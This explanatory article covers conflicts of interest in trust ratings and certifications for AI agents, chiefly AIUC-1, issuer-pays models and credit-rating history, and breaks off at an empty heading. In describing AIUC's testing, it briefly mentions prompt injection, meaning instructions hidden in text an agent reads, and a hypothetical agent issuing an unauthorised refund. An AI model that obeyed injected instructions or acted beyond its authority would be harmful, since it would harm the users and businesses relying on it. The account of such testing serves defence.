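# Conflicts of interest in commercial trust ratings for AI agents

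## What are trust ratings for AI agents, and who pays for them?

An AI agent is software that acts on behalf of a person or company and chooses many of the steps itself. Most current agents use a large language model to control other programs, so that the model can read files, send messages or spend money. According to *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for identifying agents on the internet, agents already buy supplies, book travel and sign contracts with no person involved.

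A trust rating is any certificate, score or grade that an outside party uses to tell buyers how far they can rely on an AI agent. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the agent, and the buyer is the company or person who relies on the rating when choosing an agent. The rater is the organisation that issues the rating, whether it calls itself a certifier, auditor, scorer or rating agency. The vendor often pays the rater.

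Buyers want ratings because they can check very little for themselves. The same agent may respond differently to the same request, and its behavior depends on the tools and data the buyer later connects to it. A trial before purchase covers perhaps a few dozen cases, while daily use brings thousands, some of them created by attackers. Many vendors also run the agent on their own servers, so the buyer sees its output but not the model or the safeguards.

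Using the agent does not settle the question either, because some serious faults stay hidden. In TechIntelPro's *Trust3 AI Launches Trustscore for AI Agent Risk Rating* (2026), a press release, the software company Trust3 AI describes a large American financial firm with more than 300 agents in its fraud and lending work. Staff discovered only during a regulator's audit that the agents had been storing Social Security numbers, home addresses and transaction histories without access controls. Trust3 AI does not name the firm and sells the remedy, so the story is weak evidence of how common such failures are, but it illustrates how one could go unnoticed. The agent may also change after the sale. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The certificate stays valid, although the auditors never examined the software now running.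 Economists call a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it a credence good.

### Certificates, reports, scores and grades

A certifier checks a product or company against a written standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, holds a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, the certificate was based on more than 5,000 simulated attacks and allowed ElevenLabs to insure its agents' actions in February 2026. A certificate doesn't show the buyer whether an agent passed easily or barely.

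An attestation report contains an auditor's opinion on claims that a company makes about itself, the tests behind that opinion, and any exceptions. The buyer has to read it and decide whether the exceptions matter. A familiar example in software is SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's security controls, under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It covers the company and its systems, and agents only indirectly. Courtney and colleagues let a vendor cite SOC 2 reports in an agent's "Trust Card", a signed file that describes the agent. Under the companion *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), such a report can count towards the agent's safety score. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell that it may partly reflect an opinion about the company's controls.

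Some trust ratings are numerical scores, such as Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), a security ranking of more than 100 agents published in June. The score, described in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, combines how easily an attacker could compromise an agent, how much damage would follow, and how well the agent's defences reduce the risk. Adversa AI rates only the default configuration and states that the result is neither a hands-on security audit nor a certification. Readers could easily suppose otherwise from SecurityWeek's headline, *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*.

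Any single overall score also hides differences between its parts. The *Trust Index Open Specification* gives the example of two invented agents, a travel agent with an overall score of 69 and a trading bot with 62. The travel agent scores 90 for identity (how well outsiders can establish who stands behind it) but only 15 for solvency (its ability to pay for damage). The trading bot scores 55 for identity and 85 for solvency. A buyer who wants to delegate payments and looks only at the overall scores would wrongly pick the travel agent. For that reason, the specification keeps the overall score only for older software.

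A graded rating sorts what it rates into a few classes, usually labeled with letters. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, runs RiskRubric, which converts a 0–100 score into a grade from A to F. The score draws on automated attacks and public information about transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. RiskRubric began in September 2025 with AI models, the part of an agent that produces text and decisions. A buyer can learn little from a model's A about an agent that can also delete files or move money. The Alliance announced a new platform for the third quarter of 2026.

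For agents themselves, the Alliance has the Agentic Trust Framework, whose levels are modelled on a career ladder. According to RNWY's *AI Agent Trust Scores*, an agent starts as an "Intern" and may only read data for at least two weeks. It then moves up to "Junior", where it may recommend actions for a person to approve, and can eventually reach "Executive". An agent gains a level by behaving consistently over time, so the scheme suits a company monitoring its own agents better than a buyer comparing unfamiliar ones.

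### The market at the end of 2026

| Type of rating | Who computes the result | Who pays | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for agents (AIUC-1) | The certifier, against a written standard | The vendor | In use, with a named customer |
| Management-system certificates (ISO/IEC 42001) | An accredited certification firm | The company that wants the certificate | In use |
| Published rankings (RiskRubric, AIRQ) | The rater, by its own formula | No vendor fee known | Available, but RiskRubric began with models |
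| Scores in governance software (Trustscore) | The software, from the customer's own systems | The company that runs the agents | On sale, customers unnamed |
| Agent registries for online commerce (Experian) | The registry's operator | Probably those who query it | Launched in April 2026 |
| Reputation scores from blockchain records | Competing scorers | Varies, and some scores are free | Running, with thin data |
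| Score providers in the Agent Name Service | Competing providers | Not laid down | Draft |

Certification is the most settled part of this market. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and responsibilities through which it governs its use of AI. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes the procedure. Auditors first spend one or two days reviewing documents. Some weeks later they return for three to nine days or more to check whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year, often on a sample of the controls. Tamura is a manager at Schellman, a firm that already carries out these audits. The audit does not test any particular agent, so a vendor can run a good management system and still sell an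 agent that leaks data. A buyer cannot tell whether this is the case from a certification logo on the vendor's website.

Trust3 AI sells its Trustscore to companies that run AI agents, mostly for use by compliance, security and legal staff. The software finds the agents in a customer's systems and gives each a score for security, safety, compliance and accountability. Trust3 AI says its customers include leading companies in finance, healthcare and technology, but it doesn't name any. The score is a management tool when used internally and becomes a trust rating when the company shows it to a regulator or client. Trust3 AI is then rating the agents of its own customer, which has the most to gain from a good score.

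The credit bureau Experian offers a service, Agent Trust, for the shops that agents visit. It ties each agent to a verified consumer and keeps a registry that continually scores agents on their behaviour. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which handle traffic for websites, have joined the scheme. An article from theCUBE Research reports a charge for each query, though its author promotes a rival scheme, so its criticism should be read with that in mind. If the merchants who look up agents pay that charge, this is the closest the market has to a rating paid for by its users. RNWY, which itself sells scores, reports a similar arrangement from August 2025, when the payment processor Worldpay built checks by the identity firm Trulioo into its service. These raters try to establish whether an agent acts for a real person and behaves properly at the checkout, not whether it will summarise a hospital's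 patient records correctly. Their methods are also new. The head of Vouched, another identity firm, admitted that it had no established mechanism and used "a proprietary heuristic".

Other scorers work from public blockchain records. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives each agent a public entry to which anyone can add feedback. Its designers chose not to include a formula for turning this feedback into a score. RNWY bases its scores partly on the age of the reviewers' accounts. It gives the example of an agent with 99 reviewers whose accounts were all created on the same day, which strongly suggests that one party wrote every review.

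Publishing how a score is calculated does not necessarily make it useful to buyers. MolTrust, a Zurich company, publishes both the formula and the data for its solvency score, so anyone can check the result. But in *June 2026. Big names. Big announcement. All that AI. Same trust model* (2026), the company concedes that most agents score zero because their balances come from credit grants rather than blockchain deposits. The score therefore can't help a buyer choose among those agents. VIZI's *Credit scoring for the autonomous economy*, a marketing page with no named customers, describes a scale from 300 to 850, the same range as the American FICO credit score. The shared range does not mean that VIZI has decades of repayment data, as FICO does.

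The Agent Name Service would create a new class of raters, called "Trust Index providers". The service ties each agent to an internet domain name, and a registration authority confirms who controls the domain. Providers would combine these records with audits, insurance policies, user complaints and other evidence, then score each agent from 0 to 100 on integrity, identity, solvency, behaviour and safety. Under the *Trust Index Open Specification*, a payment agent might look up an invoicing agent, find 95 for identity but 12 for solvency, and refuse to send it $50,000. Search services could also rank low-scoring agents lower, which would give vendors a commercial reason to care about their scores. Any organisation could become a provider and choose its own weights, so two providers could score the same agent differently from the same evidence. A consortium would approve the auditors and other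 verifiers who supply evidence, but the specification does not require approval for the providers who compute the scores, and it has no rule about who pays them.

The identity part of this plan is already in early use, but the scoring part is less advanced. The draft by Courtney and colleagues expired on 15 October 2026. On 10 November the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, adopted the Agent Name Service with the support of eleven organisations. Another of its projects, the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, already supports checks of these identities. The seven documents the foundation announced cover naming, registration, public records, monitoring and authentication, but not scoring. The Agent Name Service website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, offers working software for registering an agent and checking its record, but still presents the specifications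 as drafts and lets each application decide what an agent may do.

Other drafts are at an earlier stage. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes a score from 0 to 1 and invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to become score providers. Hood treats each provider's formula as proprietary and as the basis on which providers compete, and describes the text as an early working draft. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25*, also unfinished, instead sets out a common method for computing the score.

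### Issuer-pays, investor-pays and accreditation

A rater has a conflict of interest when it owes buyers an honest judgement but has another interest, usually financial, that the judgement could help or harm. The conflict exists even if the rater doesn't give in to it, as when a certifier fails its best customer.

In the issuer-pays model, the vendor being rated pays the rater. The name comes from the bond market, where the issuer of a bond pays an agency such as Moody's or S&P to grade it. Everyone can read the result free of charge, but a rater who depends on the vendor's fee has a reason to please the vendor. In the investor-pays model, those who rely on the rating pay for it, for instance through a subscription. This removes the vendor's fee, but subscribers can pass a grade on to people who have not paid, which makes the work hard to fund. A large subscriber may also have its own reasons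 to want a particular result.

The start-up iAgentFi advertises issuer-pays, in which the rated party pays for its rating, as a virtue. In *A credit bureau for autonomous agents*, it promises grades from AAA to D for agents that hold money, free for anyone to read. In the same passage, it criticises existing scorers for taking money from the people they score, although its own model does the same. As safeguards, it plans to publish its fees in advance, have a committee decide each grade, and rate twenty agents without being asked before it accepts a paying customer. These safeguards were untested in spring 2026. iAgentFi had rated no agent, its method was open for public comment until 19 May, and it planned its first paid rating for the last quarter of the year.

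Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that a rater is competent and impartial. Firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are usually accredited, in Britain by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Accreditation gives buyers some assurance about how a certifier works, but the accreditor does not repeat each audit, and the certified company still pays the certifier. Accreditors also charge the firms they accredit, so they have a milder version of the same conflict.

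A rating firm can have a conflict of interest even if no vendor pays it. TheCUBE Research argues that no organisation should both supply the evidence for a rating and deliver the verdict. Experian's registry collects the behavioural record, computes the score and sells access to it, so an agent's owner who disputes the score has to appeal to the firm that produced both the record and the score.

When vendors pay for ratings, the most direct conflict of interest is the payment. A certifier that fails many applicants may lose them to a more lenient competitor, and the buyers who would prefer the strict certifier do not pay for the ratings.

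Rating shopping means seeking several ratings, or several versions of one, and showing buyers only the best. It can happen even when every rater is honest. If Trust Index providers can reach different scores from the same evidence, a vendor can approach five of them and advertise the highest score, and the buyer will never know about the other four. MolTrust asks which of two conflicting scores an agent is supposed to believe, and suggests that it might be the cheapest.

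Bundled services are advice, software or insurance that the rater sells alongside the rating. Tamura describes an optional readiness review that finds a company's gaps before the formal ISO/IEC 42001 audit. When one firm sells both the review and the audit, a failed audit also reflects badly on its earlier advice. Selling insurance could instead encourage strict testing, since the insurer pays for an agent's mistakes, though it earns premiums only from the customers it accepts.

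## How does AIUC-1 certification work, and whose interests meet in it?

AIUC-1 is the most developed certificate made specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), co-founded by Rune Kvist, its chief executive, and Rajiv Dattani, launched it in 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, the company modelled its standard on SOC 2 and Moody's credit ratings. As with both of those, the company being assessed pays for AIUC-1 certification.

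The standard contains more than 50 controls, or specific safeguards, such as access limits and activity logs. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the first firm to audit against the standard, sorts them into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The society area covers misuse that could harm the public, such as cyberattacks.

In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response uses the hypothetical case of an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund to show how the controls fit together. The vendor can produce the agent's transaction limits, the records of its tool calls and the settings that restrict it to approved tools. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control. A tester then tries to make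 the agent act outside its authority. Some other controls, including those on quality management, are optional, so two agents with the same certificate may have passed different sets of checks.

### From scoping to insurance

Schellman says an assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC does some of the work itself, and outside firms do the rest.

| Step | Who does the work | Who decides |
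|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The vendor and its auditor | Mainly the vendor |
| Gap assessment | AIUC's team, by Schellman's account | AIUC |
| Fixing the gaps | The vendor, with AIUC's help | The vendor |
| Technical testing | AIUC | AIUC |
| Audit | An outside firm that the vendor chooses | The auditor |
| Certificate | AIUC, after reviewing the audit | AIUC |
| Quarterly retest | AIUC | AIUC |
| Insurance (if the vendor wants it) | AIUC, with outside insurers | AIUC and the insurers |

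The vendor hires the auditor, pays for the certification and pays a premium if it wants insurance. Buyers rely on the result without paying AIUC or the auditor, so AIUC-1 is an issuer-pays rating.

The vendor and auditor first agree which agent the certificate will cover. Schellman expects a company with several agents to start with the riskiest, such as those that make the most decisions alone or handle the most sensitive data, but the vendor chooses. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include, which gives it room to choose an easy scope. AIUC has proposed a definition, but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary rather than for AIUC-1.

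**Gap assessment and repair.** AIUC's team then compares the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures with the standard. In Schellman's account, the same team helps the vendor to "remediate any gaps and develop the missing pieces", which can mean rewriting policies or changing the technical safeguards. AIUC then tests the agent it helped to prepare and later decides whether to certify it.

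In its one-sentence summary of its certification model, AIUC says that outside auditors assess the controls, AIUC runs recurring tests, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material. The summary does not mention help with repairs. The claim that AIUC provides such help therefore rests on Schellman, which works closely with AIUC and would gain little by inventing it. It is unclear whether AIUC keeps the staff who advise apart from the staff who test.

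The work may also differ between auditors. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, says on its sales page, *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, that it works with the vendor to gather evidence and identify gaps, and promises "practical recommendations". It does not specify who closes the gaps. Schellman insists that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, which it can say partly because AIUC does the consulting.

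AIUC tests the agent by attacking it in conditions meant to resemble real use. It looks for false statements presented as fact, leaks of private data, harmful answers and unsafe use of tools. It also tries prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Fieldguide (2026), announcing a certificate for its own audit software, described thousands of scenarios that AIUC derives from real incidents. According to Sensiba, the vendor can fix weaknesses found in testing before the agent is certified. This is good for the agent's users, but the certificate describes the repaired agent and doesn't show how it first performed. The vendor receives the test results and audit report with the certificate, so a buyer can ask to see all three.

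An auditor chosen by the vendor reviews the operational, legal and technical evidence and judges whether it meets the standard. According to Sensiba, this includes the code, configuration and logs of the agent in live use. The auditor relies on tests that AIUC ran, and AIUC then relies on the auditor's report to decide on the certificate. Each checks part of the other's work, but no third party repeats the tests.

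The certificate lasts 12 months, with tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a company that sells a customer-service agent. These retests partly address the problem of agents that change after their audit. However, a vendor that replaced the underlying model the day after a retest could run the new version for almost three months before AIUC tested again, unless the change triggered a test. AIUC recommends such triggers to banks, listing new models, prompts, tools and permissions among the changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest.

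Once certified, a vendor can buy insurance against its agent's mistakes. The first policy went to ElevenLabs. TBPN Digest reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from the agent's false statements, and that traditional insurers back it. When AIUC launched publicly in 2025, Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* put the maximum cover at $50 million.

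Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from a company that sells security tests for AI, describes AIUC as an intermediary without an insurer's licence. A partner such as Beazley pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission. If that is right, AIUC earns money from both a vendor's certification and its insurance policy. The insurance also has limits, and Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, advises company directors to ask who insures an agent and what the policy excludes.

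### Who accredits the auditors?

AIUC accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Zeltser and Mindgard both state this directly, and AIUC's own submission refers to "AIUC-1-accredited" auditors without naming any outside body. Some secondary pages give a different impression. According to the wiki page *AIUC-1*, for example, Schellman is an auditor accredited by ANAB, the American body that accredits certification firms.

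The confusion arises because the same firms audit against more than one standard. Schellman's ANAB accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. When Schellman announced its new role in February 2026, its chief executive, Avani Desai, described the firm in a single sentence as the first ANAB-accredited certification body for ISO 42001 and the first *authorized* auditor for AIUC-1. Sensiba also has ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, the British standards company, has three accreditations for it, from ANAB and from the Dutch and British accreditors. None of these accreditations covers AIUC-1.

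Buyers are likely to read "accredited auditor" as a sign of outside supervision, but no higher body checks how AIUC chooses its auditors. ANAB does not write ISO/IEC 42001, test the companies or insure them, while AIUC does the equivalent of all three for its own scheme. To keep this work, an auditor has to satisfy both the vendor that hires it and AIUC, which can presumably withdraw its accreditation. AIUC could use that power against a careless auditor, but also against one whose strictness was costing AIUC customers.

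### Customers, auditors and funding at the end of 2026

Schellman was the only auditor at first, but the group has grown quickly. The wiki page *AIUC-1* lists the British firm LRQA as running a pilot. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, announced provisional accreditation on 13 May. BSI offers an Operational Controls Audit, which covers governance, policies and processes. Sensiba could already offer audits under provisional accreditation before it announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). Having more auditors relieves the bottleneck that a single firm created, but it also lets vendors look for a more lenient auditor.

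Besides ElevenLabs, the certified companies include UiPath, which sells automation software, and Fieldguide, whose AI agents help with audit and advisory work. KPMG describes itself as the first of the Big Four accounting networks to have a certified AI capability. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported on 18 November that BlackLine was presenting itself as the first financial operations platform with the certificate.

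Most of these announcements claim a first of some kind. The certificate clearly has marketing value, and a vendor benefits most by getting it before its competitors. The announcements cannot show how strict AIUC is, because a vendor that failed would have no reason to say so. Without knowing how many applicants failed or gave up, nobody outside AIUC can tell whether the certificate separates good agents from bad ones or mainly identifies vendors willing to pay and fix problems.

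AIUC raised its first $15 million in 2025, in a round led by the technology investor Nat Friedman. Other investors included the venture firms Emergence and Terrain, as well as Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 Neely, a consultant in Sydney, reported that AIUC had raised a further $40 million but did not name the investors. Venture investors expect a company to grow, and AIUC can grow only by certifying and insuring more agents. This puts pressure on AIUC to make its tests easier to pass, even if every employee wants them to be hard.

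### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body behind SOC 2, which has far more standing than AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the partnership on 19 October. The two organisations presented their joint product as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), an independent guide for accountants from The Professions Cloud.

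Combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2 makes technical sense. AIUC-1 tests what an agent does when somebody tries to trick it, which SOC 2 does not, but it covers less about the rest of the company. A buyer who now has to read two reports from two sources could get both at once. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments on the changes until mid-January, according to its own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

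The partnership could give the AICPA's members a new service to sell as many clients adopt agents, and it gives AIUC the backing of a well-known professional body. That backing does not by itself mean that the AICPA supervises AIUC-1. Zeltser contrasts SOC 2, which the AICPA governs, with AIUC-1, which rests on AIUC's own authority. The partnership would narrow that difference if it gave the AICPA a say over AIUC-1's rules, tests or choice of auditors, but not if it were purely commercial.

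If the AICPA receives a share of the revenue from each certificate, it will have an interest in how many are sold and will be less suited to act as a neutral supervisor. A fixed fee or no payment would create a weaker interest. Buyers who treat the AICPA's name as a guarantee should ask whether and how it is paid.

### Overlapping roles

Several organisations have more than one role in the AIUC-1 system. ElevenLabs holds a certificate, bought the first policy and, according to the wiki page *AIUC-1*, also contributed to the standard. A company that helps to write the rules may know better than others which safeguards work, but it may also steer the rules towards safeguards it already has.

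KPMG is in a similar position, since it holds a certificate and belongs to the profession that the AICPA wants to involve in certifying agents. If KPMG also became an AIUC-1 auditor, it would judge other companies' agents under a scheme whose reputation affects the value of its own certificate. Fieldguide sells its certified software to audit and advisory firms, the same kind of firm that carries out AIUC-1 audits. Credo AI, which makes software for governing AI, has built the standard into its product and presents this as a path towards an independent audit. Many of the organisations best placed to criticise AIUC-1 therefore now have a commercial reason to want it to succeed, though none of these overlaps shows that anyone received a certificate undeservedly.

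The Cloud Security Alliance helped develop AIUC-1 and also runs its own schemes, RiskRubric and the Agentic Trust Framework.

AIUC's closest connection to an AI developer is with Anthropic. Kvist was Anthropic's first commercial hire, according to *What Will You Build For*, an interview published by Cosmos Institute, whose venture fund backs AIUC. Mann is an investor in AIUC, and Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, appears among the standard's contributors and consortium members. Many agents run on models from Anthropic or its competitors, so if AIUC's testing revealed a fault in the model itself, the result could help or hurt a company to which AIUC has personal and financial ties. There is no sign that these ties have affected a certificate, and people who have worked at an AI developer bring knowledge that a tester needs. The connection matters most when a buyer compares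 agents built on rival models.

Buyers have some part in the scheme through the AIUC-1 consortium, which brings together security chiefs of large companies, many of which buy AI agents. The consortium grew from more than 60 members in February 2026 to more than 250 later that year. These members lose out if the certificate is too easy to obtain, so they could counterbalance the vendors. Their influence depends on whether they can overrule AIUC or only advise it. Desai described the consortium as the standard's developer, but AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that AIUC itself develops AIUC-1, which it called a private standard.

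### The critics and the founders' reply

The main criticism is that AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zack Korman, whose argument Zeltser reports, says this "vertical integration" creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC has an interest in a favourable result at each one, because a vendor that fails cannot go on to buy the next service.

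Zeltser shares the concern and calls this chain of incentives the most consequential question about AIUC-1. Zeltser sees the closest precedent in the issuer-pays model of credit rating, which contributed to inflated grades before the 2008 financial crisis. The audit is the one major step that AIUC leaves to others. Using outside auditors reduces AIUC's control over the result, but Zeltser notes that they have a conflict of their own, because vendors choose them and they compete for repeat business. In the SOC 2 market, promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of the reports, and the same competition could make an AIUC-1 auditor less careful with the evidence.

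Another weakness is that many controls in two of the six audit areas, safety and society, call for judgement, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy them. A vendor might meet such a control with a well-written policy that its agent does not follow. Buyers should look particularly at the tests behind those two areas.

These are arguments about incentives, and Zeltser does not identify a certificate that AIUC should have refused. Zeltser recommends that buyers treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents, then check which agent, model version, tools and data the audit covered. In Zeltser's experience, new certifications earn credibility over several cycles, and AIUC-1 has only begun.

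The founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. As Zeltser reports the argument, if AIUC certified a dangerous agent to please a customer, it would itself have to pay for the accidents later. On this view, combining the certificate with the insurance is a strength. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, founders Kvist and Dattani describe standards, audits and insurance as parts of a single "AI confidence infrastructure."

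Fortune (2025) reported that Kvist considers government regulation hard to get right and believes AI companies are already retreating from their voluntary safety commitments. Kvist presents insurance as a third way to align incentives, one that can change as the technology does. This argument depends on AIUC bearing a real share of the losses, but according to Mindgard, AIUC's partners pay the claims.

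AIUC has also responded to the concern about its interests by disclosing to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in the spread of outside assurance. It said that certificates should inform a bank's judgement but never replace it, and warned that relying on a few raters or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence", in which many institutions make the same mistake because they trusted the same source. It argued that banks should be free to use any suitable framework as long as the assessor's independence and conflicts of interest are transparent. For AIUC-1, that would mean telling buyers whether the people who help a vendor close its gaps also run the vendor's tests, and how much AIUC earns when a certified vendor buys an insurance policy.

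## Does payment by the rated company inflate ratings?

A rater paid by the companies it rates will usually argue that it has a reputation to protect. If its ratings turn out to be worthless, buyers will stop trusting them, and vendors will soon stop paying for them. Economists have modeled when that threat is strong enough to keep a rater honest, and they have tested the argument on bond ratings, which the rated companies have paid for since the early 1970s.

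### When a false rating pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009 working paper, final version 2012) starts with one rating agency and an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Only a bad investment can default, meaning that the issuer fails to repay what it owes. The agency examines the investment in private and shows the issuer its report, and the issuer pays the rating fee only if it wants the report published. No issuer pays to publish a bad report, so the agency earns the fee only by calling the investment good.

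A false report carries a risk. If the agency saw that an investment was bad, called it good anyway, and the investment then defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. They forgive an honest mistake. The agency therefore inflates a rating when:

fee for a good rating > chance of being caught × future income lost

In an invented example of this rule, a certifier's tests reveal that an AI agent leaks customer data. The vendor will pay $50,000 for a certificate and nothing for a refusal. The certifier sees a 10% chance that the leak becomes public and buyers work out that it knew, in which case it would lose all its future profits, which it values at $1 million. A false certificate would bring in $50,000 but cost an average of $100,000 in lost profits (10% of $1 million), so the certifier does better by refusing. Changing any one of the three figures can reverse the result.

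| Case | Fee for a pass | Chance of being caught | Future income at stake | Average loss from lying | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | Refuse |
| Higher fee | $150,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | Certify |
| Leak harder to trace | $50,000 | 3% | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | Certify |
| Less future business | $50,000 | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | Certify |

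The fee in this calculation is the difference between what the certifier earns from a pass and what it earns from a refusal. If the vendor paid $50,000 in advance whatever the result, that payment would add nothing to the difference. Later income that depends on a pass would still count, and for AI agents that can include retest fees and a commission on insurance.

How much a vendor will pay for a rating depends on how many buyers take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into trusting ones, who do so, and sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives. If the agency calls everything good, sophisticated investors learn nothing from its reports, so a false rating has value only because trusting investors believe it.

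Suppose the vendor in the example has 100 possible buyers. Without a certificate, each buys one licence for $8,000, for a total of $800,000. With a certificate, trusting buyers take two licences each at $10,000 per licence, and sophisticated buyers refuse the higher price. If 50 buyers are trusting, the vendor takes in $1 million, a gain of $200,000, so it can pay the certifier more than the $100,000 that lying costs the certifier on average. If only 42 are trusting, the vendor gains $40,000 and won't pay enough to cover that loss. The break-even point is 45 trusting buyers, when the vendor's gain equals the certifier's average loss.

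Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in boom years because investors check less and few defaults expose a bad rating. Better tests increase the reward for inflating a rating, since trusting buyers value a good rating more and the fee rises, but they also make a rater who ignores a bad result more likely to be caught. With two raters, each gains less by lying because a second good report adds less value than the first, but each also has less future business to lose.

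The model probably overstates how honest raters are. It assumes that investors can always recognise a lie after a default, which Bolton and colleagues call a somewhat extreme assumption. It also takes the value of a good reputation as given.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates its ratings every time. This is because a trusted agency has more trust to exploit, while an agency with a doubtful reputation must first repair it. Mathis and colleagues point out that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA, the top grade, rose over eight years, other things being equal. That fits their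 model, but agencies that shared the general optimism about house prices could have produced the same trend.

In both models the agency profits because investors believe something false. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010; journal version 2013) explains inflated ratings without assuming that investors are fooled. Regulators often let a bank hold less capital against a highly rated bond, so a high grade saves the bank money even if it gives no information about the risk. When this saving is large enough, an agency can earn more by giving high grades than by investigating, and investors who know this will still buy the bonds.

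American regulators began to recognise ratings from DBRS, a Canadian agency, in 2003. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, a 2017 review by Bae, Driss and Roberts, describes a study by Kisgen and Strahan of bonds that DBRS had already rated by then. Issuers' borrowing costs fell if DBRS had rated their bonds higher than Moody's and S&P had, but did not change if its rating was the same or lower. DBRS had told investors nothing new about these bonds, so the higher ratings became more valuable because regulators now recognised them.

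### Standard & Poor's changes who pays

John Moody sold the first ratings to investors in 1909, in a printed volume. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that these ratings moved bond prices even though no regulation relied on them, so investors evidently considered them informative.

The review by Bae and colleagues gives two reasons why agencies began charging issuers in the 1970s. Photocopiers let investors share the rating manuals instead of buying them. The railway company Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970, and issuers wanted ratings to reassure nervous investors. Moody's started charging issuers that year, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) waited until July 1974. For four years, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

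*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the economy cannot explain the rise.

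S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This lowered the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for example on bonds likely to bring in higher fees.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compared ratings from the same period with what later happened to the companies. After an agency began to charge issuers, its ratings predicted defaults more accurately and earlier than those of an agency that still charged investors. Companies it rated more optimistically also tended to have higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that companies share more private information with an agency they pay, and some of it is good news.

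Both results can be true, because a company that pays may share private information with the agency and may also get the benefit of the doubt. Private information does not obviously explain why S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict was greater, although such information may matter most for weaker companies, which also have the most to gain from a better grade. The safest reading is that charging issuers raised ratings slightly without making them useless.

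Later studies of corporate bonds found effects of a similar size. Strobl and Xia, as reviewed by Bae and colleagues, compared S&P's ratings from 1999 to 2009 with those of Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was more generous, by about a fifth of a step on the rating scale on average, to companies likely to bring it more business or to switch to another agency.

Long relationships may matter more than single fees. According to the same review, Mählmann found that a company with an 11-year relationship with an agency was rated about 0.6 steps higher than a similar company with a one-year relationship. The higher ratings did not reflect lower default rates. This would be a reason to watch AI agent vendors that renew a certificate every year with the same auditor.

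### Mortgage securities before 2008

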